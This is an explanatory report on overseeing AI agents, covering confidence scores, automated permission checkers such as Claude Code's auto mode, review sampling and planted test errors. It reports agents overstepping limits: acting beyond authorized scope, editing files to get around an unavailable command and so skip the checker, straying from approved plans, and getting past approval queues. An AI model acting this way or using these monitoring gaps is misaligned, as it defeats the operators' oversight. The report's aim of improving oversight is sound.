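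A company could have its agents report two scores at each step, as Matsnev (2026) did in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*: how likely the chosen action is to help, and how incomplete the user's request is. With only one score, an agent asked to "find me a shirt" might report low confidence, which looks the same as low confidence on a hard but clear task. Or it might pick any shirt and report high confidence. With two scores, the agent has to ask a question when it rates the request as too incomplete.

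Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in a shopping test and a household simulation. Averaged over five models, adding the second score improved a combined measure of necessary and unnecessary questions by 73% on the household tasks, compared with asking for one confidence score. The results varied a lot by model. In the shopping test, GPT-5.1 asked about only 10.5% of the incomplete requests, while GLM-4.7 asked about 83%. Average task success across all the tests also fell slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%, perhaps because the extra reporting distracted the models from the task.

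The second score still doesn't measure whether the agent has permission to act. "Upload my changes" is a complete request, but an agent that uses a colleague's login to carry it out has exceeded what the request authorized. The company has to set such limits in its approval rules and access controls, so they apply whatever score the model reports.

### Training for better scores

Stated confidence can improve with training. In Hathidara (2026), *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to predict at each step whether its whole run would succeed. The training rewarded the model according to

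1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The average score is highest when the model states the true probability of success. If runs succeed 20% of the time, stating 20% gives an average score of 0.84, while stating 90% gives 0.35.

Training raised the AUROC of the confidence scores from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 on recorded runs from a household simulation, a text game and a shopping test. However, a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79–0.86. Long runs often fail, so a score that falls as a run goes on can look informative. After Hathidara removed the effect of both factors, the trained scores still had AUROCs of 0.63–0.81, while the untrained ones were near chance, so the training had added some information beyond step number and output length.

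In Matsnev's tests with GPT-5.1, run length also predicted success in the household simulation better than any of the confidence methods. Dividing 1 by the number of steps gave an AUROC of at least 0.96. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a step count. Before paying for a complicated score, a company should check that it beats such simple signals.

When Hathidara trained the agent during live runs of the household simulation, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. Much of this drop came from generally lower confidence scores, which were more accurate because most steps belonged to runs that failed. The scores also got better at ranking steps by their chance of success. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The training did not make the agent worse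 at its tasks.

The gain came from recognizing which tasks would fail. The training didn't reliably help the agent tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same household task, though it helped somewhat in the text game. This limitation matters less for a payment agent, which normally makes each payment once. An unusual invoice would rightly get a lower score, but a chance mistake on an easy invoice would probably still get a high one. Within the top 10% of steps, a higher score didn't reliably mean a higher success rate, which is a problem for a company trying to identify payments that are at least 99.9% safe.

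Xuan and colleagues trained small search agents with a related reward, which cut ECE by up to 68% and raised AUROC by up to 17%. The simplest version of the reward scores right and wrong answers equally when the model states zero confidence, so a model could do well by giving bad answers and admitting it. Their version prevents this by always rewarding a right answer more than a wrong one. Accuracy stayed close to that of agents trained only to answer correctly. These results are encouraging, but they come from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and a company that rents a large model through an API usually can't train it this way.

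### Token probabilities and repeated runs

A company can also estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities instead of asking it for a number. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If the probability is spread over many tokens, the model may be uncertain about what it is writing. In the research tasks, Li and colleagues compared stated confidence at the final step with four token-based measures, across five models and three sets of questions. Stated confidence ranked the runs best in all 15 combinations of model and question set, with an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with about 0.70 for the strongest token measure.

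In Hathidara's untrained model, by contrast, token probabilities predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments. After training, stated confidence was the better predictor, by 0.85 to 0.43 in the shopping test. Training had made the model's word choices more definite, even on steps that led to failure, so token probabilities became less informative. Many companies that sell access to models also don't provide token probabilities.

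Another approach is to run the agent several times and check whether the results agree. *GraphACM* (2026) compares the actions that an agent takes in similar situations across repeated runs. In tests with three models and three sets of tasks, this comparison predicted success better on average than stated confidence did. But when Li and colleagues compared answers across eight runs, stated confidence was the better predictor in four of six combinations of model and question set, and agreement was better in the other two.

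The payment agent could prepare an invoice payment eight times before sending it once, using up to eight times as much computing. If the account numbers differed between runs, the company would have a good reason to call a reviewer. Matching numbers could still all be wrong, for example because every run read the same outdated supplier record.

Asking different models doesn't necessarily solve this problem. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models for estimates before the work began, all three agreed about whether the change would pass on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. After being told to look for bugs, the models agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

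### Checks before using a score

A company first needs a set of outcomes from its own task. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) tested whether a correction to one model's scores on one set of mathematics problems also worked on other sets and other models. A correction based on an ordinary set improved calibration on a harder one, but a correction based on the harder set generally made calibration worse on the ordinary one. Applying one model's correction to another model also sometimes did harm. A correction that works for answering customers' questions may therefore be wrong for payments.

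The company could have the agent process old invoices whose correct payee, account and amount are already known, with the bank connection switched off. The test should use the full supplier folder, including outdated and irrelevant documents, because removing them would make the task too easy. For each action, the company should record whether it was correct and, separately, whether anyone had authorized it. Otherwise, a successful payment that nobody authorized would count as evidence that the confidence score is reliable.

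The test also needs enough errors to estimate what share of them get high scores. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 invoices produce about ten errors. If seven of them score above the threshold, the true share could be from about 35% to 93%. With 10,000 invoices and 70 of 100 errors above the threshold, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 79%. The company takes ten months to pay 10,000 invoices, but the agent can process old ones much faster. Reviewers should look closely at the payments with high scores, because those would run unchecked.

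The company then has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to predict their chance of success before starting command-line tasks. For one task, both GLM-5.2 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B predicted 88%. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Over two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2's predictions were 13 to 15 percentage points too high on average, compared with 38 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. A company that switched to the smaller model to save money but kept its old confidence threshold would let many more failures through.

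Further training of the same model can have a similar effect. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured 12 kinds of confidence score in six models and found that training on a particular task could change calibration substantially. One measure of how well the scores worked fell by as much as 0.29 between one pass through the training data and the next. Changing the prompt can matter too; the instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT's scores by more than ten points. Until the new test results are in, the company can go back to choosing payments for review by amount.

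## Letting a separate model check the action

A confidence score estimates whether an agent's action will succeed. An automated checker is a separate model that checks whether the action is harmful or goes beyond what the user authorized. For example, a payment to a supplier nobody mentioned might go through, but the checker should still block it.

Asking a different question matters more here than using a second model, because second copies of the model in Kaddour and colleagues' study were badly overconfident about whether finished work was correct.

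### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code's auto mode makes a good example because Anthropic has published its design and error rates, and outside researchers have tested it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which Claude Code handles a proposed action:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, refuse it or require a prompt.
2. It lets read-only actions and most edits to files in the working folder go ahead.
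3. It sends everything else, including most shell commands, to the checker.
4. If the checker blocks the action, the agent receives a refusal and tries another way.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Auto mode suspends the user's broadest "allow" rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python program, because they would let almost any command skip the checker. Anthropic found in June 2026 that about 48% of active command-line users had a rule that broad.

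The checker works in two stages. A fast filter first outputs a single token, "block" or "allow", under instructions to block when in doubt. If it outputs "allow", the action runs. If it outputs "block", the model processes the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower stage adds little delay overall.

In the original design, the agent received a reason for each refusal and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block. In recent versions, it usually receives only the fixed text "Blocked by classifier", which gives it less information about what would be acceptable.

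### What the checker sees

The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic leaves the explanations out because an agent that has overreached may still argue persuasively that the user would approve. When Anthropic included them along with the results of earlier tool calls, the checker did worse on a test of overreach. When the checker saw only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked some that the user had plainly requested.

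Anthropic withholds tool results from the checker partly because an attacker could plant text in a file or web page to mislead it. But the checker may then lack a fact it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job 4417, the checker can't determine whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

Claude Code now fills some of these gaps. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it looks up whether any exists and passes the result to the checker. A checker for the payment agent would need similar help. The proposed payment would include the account number, but the checker couldn't identify an outdated number unless the payment software compared it with the supplier's record.

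### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic published its first error rates for auto mode in March 2026. The table separates the fast filter from the full process.

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented data leaks missed (of 1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions the filter has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses. Here it cleared about 95% of the ordinary actions the filter had flagged and about 11% of the overreaching ones.

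The 17% miss rate is the most important figure and the least certain. It comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed. The checker has changed since March and now runs on a newer model. In the later experiment with paid testers, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, but those were chosen to be clearly dangerous.

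In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker misjudged what the user had consented to. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The checker classified a force-push as dangerous but treated the request as permission for it. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewriting the checker's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

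Even with a low false alarm rate, most blocks could be mistakes if overreach is rare. Suppose 10 of 10,010 actions are overreach. At the March rates, the checker blocks about 8 of them and 40 of the 10,000 ordinary actions, so only one block in six is correct. In auto mode, the agent handles most blocks itself, and a false alarm usually leads to one more attempt.

This also makes it hard to judge a checker by how often it blocks actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the checker is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one block, so the blocks at Gusto could be mostly false alarms.

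### Harm in real sessions

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions from May and June 2026, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. A grading model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity score of 7 or more, with 7 being damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The manually approved sessions had the higher rate of harm at every severity level Anthropic tested.

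The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but it doesn't show that the checker caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work. One Gusto engineer told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. If many users do this, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions simply because more of them involve systems where a mistake is serious. On the other hand, the agent works about nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, which may give it more chances to do damage in each session.

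The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. Then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, so auto mode would look slightly worse. Anthropic hasn't published the number of flagged sessions in each mode.

Using a model as the grader could also make auto mode's harm total too low. The checker typically misses a dangerous action because it wrongly classifies the action as authorized by the user. If the grader makes the same mistake, it will record the action as requested and won't count the harm. Human graders who didn't know which mode each session had used could check for this. To account for users choosing their own mode, Anthropic could assign modes at random or, among users who had never picked a mode, compare sessions from before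 and after it changed the default in August.

### Limits that the user didn't state

Independent tests have produced much higher miss rates than 17%, mostly on tasks with deliberately vague instructions. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, or clean up files and branches. Each request has a clear purpose but doesn't specify which items the agent may touch. The test covered 253 actions that changed something, and 81% of those outside the permitted scope went ahead.

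Part of the problem was that 36.8% of the actions never reached the checker. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent often edited files in the project folder to get the same result, and auto mode allows such edits without a check. Among the 160 actions the checker judged, it missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones, so it was about as likely to block a permitted action as a forbidden one. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different.

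Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, investigated why checkers do so badly on these tasks. They ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions. In one example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so, and the checker let the agent delete someone else's.

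Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the earlier tool results. Yang and colleagues then stated the limits in one sentence added to each request and submitted the same actions to the checkers again.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved: limits unstated → stated | Permitted actions blocked: limits unstated → stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
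| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Claude Code's starting miss rate is 67% here and 54% in the original run because the checker doesn't always give the same answer. Over three rounds with the same 24 forbidden actions, the checker missed 13, 10 and 16.

Stating the limits also changed the agents' behavior. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, while a busy user's instructions may not be. Even so, a company would probably gain more from writing down its limits than from buying a better checker. Switching to a stronger checker model didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code.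 It did for Claude Code, but only because the stronger model refused to complete the second stage of the check, and Claude Code treats that refusal as a block.

Some errors remained even with clear limits. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. When told the limits, nine models tested as checkers missed 60% of forbidden cancellations if they couldn't see those results and 4% if they could. So even when the user has stated clear limits, withholding tool results from the checker, as Claude Code does, can make it miss many more forbidden actions.

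Codex's checker rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how risky it is. In one run with the limits stated, it gave 30 forbidden actions a low authorization rating and a medium risk rating, then approved 16 of them. In its written reasons, it usually mentioned that the effects were small or reversible. That reasoning may be sensible for an unrequested calendar edit, but a user who has explicitly ruled something out would expect the checker to block it.

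### Commands that hide their effects

A checker that reads only the text of a command can't always tell what the command will do, and a person shown an uninformative prompt has the same difficulty. `make clean` normally deletes the output of an earlier build, but its effect depends on the project's Makefile. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one project whose Makefile deletes only the build output and another whose Makefile also deletes the source code.

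Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on 682 tasks in which an ordinary coding request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of them, compared with 19.7% without a checker. On 102 tasks with the danger hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 62.7% with the checker and 71.6% without it. The researchers replaced Claude with other models as both agent and checker, so Anthropic's product might do better or worse.

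They then built a checker called Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox, records what the command changes or tries to send, and gives another model a short report. Caper keeps the changes if that model approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. When Caper replaced the built-in checker in Claude Code, with the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the first set and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the second.

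The report of effects also reduced false alarms. Wu and colleagues paired each hidden-danger task with a harmless one that had the same request and command. Their checker blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks without the report and 1.0% with it. Like YoloFS, Caper can't test an email or a bank transfer and then undo it.

### Where a person should still decide

Careful human review may still do better than a checker. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually examines every action, and it advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

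Volunteers who were told the consequence still refused only about 76% of unsafe requests, so the experiments on reviewers don't prove that careful people catch more than 83% of overreach. But those volunteers were judging someone else's invented task. A user who asked for old files to be deleted knows whether that included a colleague's files, which is the information the checkers in Yang and colleagues' study lacked. The case for human review is therefore strongest when the reviewer knows the system and has only a few decisions to make.

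Some users already divide the work this way. The Gusto engineer verifies each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, a manager set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people.

Claude Code's defaults have moved quickly toward auto mode. The mode began as a research preview on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August it became the default on most individual and team plans. According to the December version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, it is also the default in interactive terminal sessions and the VS Code editor on any plan, from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code.

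Codex's checker has a narrower role, reviewing only requests to go beyond the sandbox, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. In a sample of internal work from March 2026, OpenAI found the checker approved 99.1% of these requests. This rate shows that the checker rarely interrupts people, but not how many dangerous requests it would stop.

A company that wants a person to approve production changes in Claude Code should therefore write a rule that requires a prompt for those changes. Claude Code still applies such rules in auto mode, before the checker runs.

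## Comparing and combining the patterns

Suppose the payment company can afford 100 reviews a month, at a cost of $300, and its reviewer catches 60% of the wrong payments they see. The company could use all 100 reviews for any one of the three patterns.

| How the company uses its 100 reviews | Expected loss in those payments | Loss prevented or recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the 100 largest before they run | $35,000 | $21,000 |
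| Hold the 100 with the lowest confidence, if they include half the errors | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| Hold the 100 with the lowest confidence, if the score ranks no better than chance | $5,000 | $3,000 |
| Review a random 100 afterwards, if the company recovers half of each loss | $5,000 | $1,500 |

The catch rate is the same in every row, so the result depends mostly on how much of the $50,000 expected loss comes from the chosen payments. Random review comes last partly because it starts after the money has left. But only random review lets the company estimate how often the agent makes mistakes across all its payments.

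### Assumptions that change the order

Approval ranks first because a tenth of the payments account for 70% of the expected loss. If every payment were the same size, any 100 would account for about $5,000 of expected loss, and requiring human approval for them would prevent $3,000 of it. Routing would then outperform approval with any confidence score that predicted errors better than chance.

With the original payment sizes, routing does better than approval if the 100 least confident payments include more than seven of the ten errors. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for routing, that requires an AUROC of about 0.9. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 at the end of the research tasks and was close to chance on finished code, so most companies shouldn't expect to reach 0.9 by asking the agent how confident it is.

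The reviewer may also catch a larger share of errors in one kind of review than in the other. People miss more errors when errors are rare, and about one in 100 of the largest payments is wrong, compared with five in 100 of the payments the agent is least confident about if routing works. If the catch rate on large payments fell below 43% while the rate on routed payments stayed at 60%, routing would prevent more loss. But payments that are hard for the agent may also be hard for the reviewer.

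Even random review saves the company more than approval does if waiting for approval costs it more than $195 per payment on average, for example in lost early-payment discounts. After review costs, approval saves $20,700 and random review saves $1,200, but random review delays no payments.

Finding and fixing the cause of an error could be worth more than any figure in the table. If large payments go wrong as often as small ones, good routing gives the most chances to do this, catching three wrong payments a month on average, while approval and random review catch 0.6 each. However, random review can uncover a fault that affects only small payments made with high confidence, which the other two patterns would not select.

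### Where each pattern works and fails

| Pattern | Works when | Fails when | What can cover the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-action approval | A few actions carry most of the possible harm, and the request shows their effects | Small actions add up, the request hides the danger, or the reviewer stops reading | Limits on totals, planted test requests, random review of smaller actions |
| Sampling review | Errors recur, and the company can repair or absorb the harm | A single error is catastrophic | Approval for actions that nobody can undo |
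| Confidence routing | Wrong actions get lower scores, and a reviewer can correct them | The agent is confidently wrong, or confident about something nobody authorized | Approval based on stakes, random review of confident actions |

A company could try to combine stakes and confidence by ranking actions by the value of reviewing them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes basing this ranking on the chance of error, whether a reviewer can act on it, the impact and the cost. In a test where 20% of answers were reviewed, this ranking nearly tied with one based on risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on a second measure, but that result depends on the paper's assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

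*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tested a similar idea on 25 combinations of a human reader and a task, with 5% to 50% of cases reviewed. Ranking cases by both the payoffs and what the reader could add beat ranking them by payoffs alone when the reader's input had room to change the decision. It had no consistent advantage in a setting meant to leave no such room. The fuller ranking is therefore worth trying once a company has good estimates of its reviewers' strengths, but few companies have them at the start.

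### Confidence can add reviews but shouldn't remove approvals

A simpler combination starts with the approval rule and uses the agent's confidence to choose further actions for review. It is also tempting to let large payments skip approval when the agent is very confident.

Suppose the 100 largest payments are all about the same size. The company lets the 25 with the highest confidence go without approval and uses those reviews for the 25 least confident of the other 900 payments. If the score has an AUROC of 0.8, the loss prevented rises from $21,000 to about $22,400 a month, a gain of about $1,400. If the score is no better than chance, the loss prevented falls to $16,000 a month, a drop of $5,000.

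It would do better to keep all 100 approvals and pay $75 for 25 extra reviews of smaller payments. The extra reviews would prevent about $2,000 in losses with the better score and $250 with the useless one, so they are worth the cost either way.

A system can also set a stricter confidence threshold where the stakes are higher. *BatteryLake* (Zhu, Wang and Wen, 2026) describes a system that does this, with agents that extract facts about battery experiments from web pages and papers. The threshold for a battery's chemistry is so strict that a person almost always reviews it, while less important descriptions pass more easily. Reviewing almost every value may be good enough for a database entry that someone can correct later, but for a large payment or a deletion, the company needs a rule that holds the action for approval whatever the score.

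Zhu and colleagues calculate the share of errors that remain by multiplying the share of decisions accepted automatically by the error rate among those decisions. They note that this assumes the reviewers are always right. If routing sends five of the payment agent's ten errors to a reviewer, five wrong payments remain under this formula. If the reviewer misses 40% of the errors they receive, two more get through, so seven remain.

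### Checking the threshold with random reviews

With confidence routing, a company learns nothing about the actions that no person reviews. Suppose a reviewer checks the 100 payments with the lowest confidence scores out of 1,000 and finds three wrong. At a 60% catch rate, about five of the 100 were probably wrong. The reviewer could get this same result whether the score works well and only five of the 900 unreviewed payments are wrong, or the score is useless and 5% of all payments are wrong. In the second case, another 45 errors got through and cost the company $225,000.

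Random reviews of the unseen payments can show whether the score is working. In 300 such reviews spread over several months, the reviewer would find about one error if it was working and about nine if 5% of all payments were wrong. Smaller differences take far longer to detect.

Sampling from every confidence band ensures that no band goes unchecked. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) tested this on GPT-5.5's answers to a benchmark of academic questions, of which 80.5% were right. With 200 human labels, the estimated accuracy was typically off by 2.5 percentage points when each band's share of the sample matched its share of the answers, and by 4.6 points when every band got the same number of labels. By the standard formula, a simple random sample of 200 would be off by about 2.8 points, so matching the bands' shares helps only a little, and labeling the same number from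 each band makes the overall estimate worse.

A company may still want extra reviews where it expects the score to fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends reviewing a sample of cases that an automated monitor didn't flag, including kinds it is likely to miss, and then weighting the results to match the normal mix of cases. For the payment agent, this could mean checking more payments to suppliers that have recently changed banks, because an outdated record can produce a high confidence score for the wrong account. The company should still select payments at random within each group, as in the system for auditing and rewarding agents proposed in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026).

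The company could combine the patterns by requiring human approval for its 100 largest payments and the 50 others with the lowest confidence scores, then reviewing a random 50 of the remaining 850 afterwards. With an AUROC of 0.8, this would prevent or recover about $24,200 a month at a cost of $600. The random reviews contribute less than $200 of the $24,200, barely more than they cost, but without them the company would have little evidence about the payments that ran without approval.

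### Testing reviewers with planted requests

All these calculations assume that the reviewer catches 60% of errors. The company can check this figure by planting errors in the approval queue, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written for the Australian government. They also suggest having someone judge old cases with plenty of time, then replaying those cases and comparing the judgments with what reviewers catch at their normal workload.

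A small test gives only a rough estimate of the reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If the reviewer catches 60 of 100, the range is about 50% to 70%. But planting 100 errors in one month would probably make the reviewer more alert than usual. Planting five a month would keep errors rare, but the company would need 20 months to reach 100.

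A fake payment placed directly in the approval queue tests only the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a broader test, in which a company spreads planted flaws across all its agents' activity and measures what share gets past both the automated monitors and the people. The payment company could give its agent 100 altered invoices and block the resulting payments at the bank connection. If the selection rules sent 40 of them to the reviewer and the reviewer caught 24, the reviewer's catch rate would be 60%, but 76 of the 100 errors would have got through. Because 60 of those 76 never reached the reviewer, the company should improve its selection rules before it trains its reviewer.

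*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also proposes measuring how long it takes to flag an action, review the flag and repair the damage. For payments reviewed after they are made, these times would show how much time the recipient has to spend the money.

The test should also check that a refusal stops the action. Jarmak built an approval queue and later found that some scripts could bypass it when a required component was missing, so even a reviewer with perfect judgment could not have stopped them. Jarmak therefore recommends sending a real rejection through the system, in a contained environment, to see whether anything still runs.

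If reviewers miss too many planted requests, the company may be sending them too many requests to review. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company should slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. In Turan's simulation of reviewer fatigue, doubling the number of requests a reviewer could handle before tiring, from 25 to 50, cut the share of dangerous actions that got through at the best setting from 42% to 22%. Turan assumed the fatigue curve, but the result suggests that a second reviewer could help as much as a better filter.

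### Approving a plan

For a long job, a person can review the plan once and then let the agent carry it out, so a 30-step job needs one careful reading instead of 30 prompts. People may also read plans more closely than individual prompts, although the higher rejection rate for plans in Claude Code doesn't prove it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of agents as everyday assistants, users could add, delete, edit and split steps before the agent started, so they could fix a poor plan instead of just rejecting it.

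The disadvantage is that the reviewer may not see later departures from the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) calls this mismatch the "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap". An agent can have a sensible reason to depart from its plan, such as a missing file, and still do something the reviewer would have refused.

One possible remedy is to remind the agent of the plan. *From Plan to Action* (2026) tests coding agents under eight plan settings, including one that repeats the plan every five steps. But a reminder is still only an instruction to the model. For consequential actions, software outside the model should compare each tool call with the approved plan and ask for approval again if the call isn't in it. The plan must be specific for this to work, because software can check whether a command deletes the table named in the plan, but not whether it counts as "tidying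 up the database".

Plan approval resembles a standing approval, such as choosing "don't ask again" for a command. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, form of input or resource, and making it revocable. Higher-risk actions should either not qualify for standing approval or need fresh confirmation at set intervals. The same limits make sense for plans, and approval of a plan should also expire when the job ends.

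### A bulk email

An agent might have to email 5,000 customers about a price change. Each email is low-stakes by itself, so a rule applied to one email at a time would let them all through. Asking a person to approve each email would be just as bad. The person should instead approve the mailing as a whole, including the template, the rule for selecting recipients and the number of recipients. Software should then block any message outside those terms.

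The company can also generate every message first and check a random 60 before sending any. If 5% of the messages show the wrong price, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one, and a reviewer who catches 60% of errors has an 84% chance of noticing at least one. If only five of the 5,000 are wrong, the sample will probably miss them all. Confidence routing could help here by holding messages to customers with unusual contracts. Reviewing messages after they are sent can improve only the next mailing.

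### A database migration

Suppose the agent has to copy customer addresses into a new table and delete the old one. Plan approval suits the copying, because the old table stays intact and the company can redo the copy if it goes wrong. The deletion needs its own approval after the copy is complete, however confident the agent is. The company should also keep a backup that the agent's account can't delete.

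A random sample is a poor check on the copy. If the table has two million rows and a reviewer finds no errors in 300 of them, up to 1% of the rows, or 20,000 addresses, could still be wrong. Software can compare every row, and the person who approves the deletion should see the result.

The agent may also run into a problem the plan doesn't cover. If the disk fills up halfway through, the agent might delete an old log table to make room. The agent could be right that this will work, so a confidence threshold might let the command run. A gate that checks deletions against the plan would stop it.

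### Routine refunds

Human approval of small refunds usually costs more than it saves. If an agent issues 2,000 refunds a month, averaging $30, and 2% are wrong, the expected loss is about $1,200, while reviewing every refund at $3 each would cost $6,000. At the average error rate, and with a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, approval is worth its cost only for refunds above $250. The company should therefore require approval above roughly that amount, with a limit on each customer's total so that nobody can collect a large sum in small refunds.

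Confidence routing is easier to use here than for large payments. A $30 refund needs review only if its chance of being wrong is above 17%, so a fairly coarse score may be enough. Reviewing 50 random refunds a month would cost another $150 and show whether the error rate was rising. The sample should include requests that the agent turned down, because a wrongly refused refund involves no payment for an approval gate to hold.

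If the refunds go well, the company may want to raise the $250 limit. Jarmak recommends expanding an agent's authority one type of action at a time, because hundreds of correct actions of one type are little evidence that the agent will handle another type correctly. The company also needs to record what reviewers change. If a reviewer approves every refund but often corrects the amount first, the approval rate is 100% even though the agent would often have refunded the wrong amount on its own. Jarmak would always require human approval for irreversible actions with wide effects, regardless of the agent's record.

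### Amazon's tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts agents' actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions run on their own, medium-risk actions run while an operator is made aware of them, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for approval. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, with timeouts that pass a request to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default.

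This agrees with using stakes to decide which actions must wait for approval. The middle tier is the least certain, because telling an operator about an action helps only if the operator can reverse it in time.

The AWS guidance on critical decisions has stricter defaults. It lets agents read data freely but requires one reviewer for low-risk changes and tighter approval for financial transactions, deletions and external messages. Applying these rules literally to the refund agent would cost at least $6,000 a month to guard against $1,200 in losses. AWS also warns that reviewing everything leads people to approve without reading, so a company should add dollar thresholds to these categories before using them.

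AWS also advises using fixed rules to make the final decision on an action's tier. If a model reads the same untrusted material as the agent, hidden instructions in that material could cause it to rate a dangerous action as low-risk. The agent's stated confidence has a similar weakness, since a forged document that misleads the agent can also make it more confident.

AWS recommends logging every approval decision and looking for signs of reviewer fatigue. However, neither set of guidance calls for planted errors or for random review of actions that run without approval. A company that followed only this advice could have a complete record of its approvals and still not know how many errors got through.

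### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These uses would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that pays supplier invoices.

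Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, and the measures must suit its risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware that they may rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
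- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum catch rate. Its most specific rule requires two qualified people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces at a distance, before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

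A combination of approval, routing and random review could therefore satisfy Article 14 if it suited the system's risks. Random review alone would be harder to defend for irreversible decisions, since oversight under Article 14 is meant first to prevent or minimize harm.

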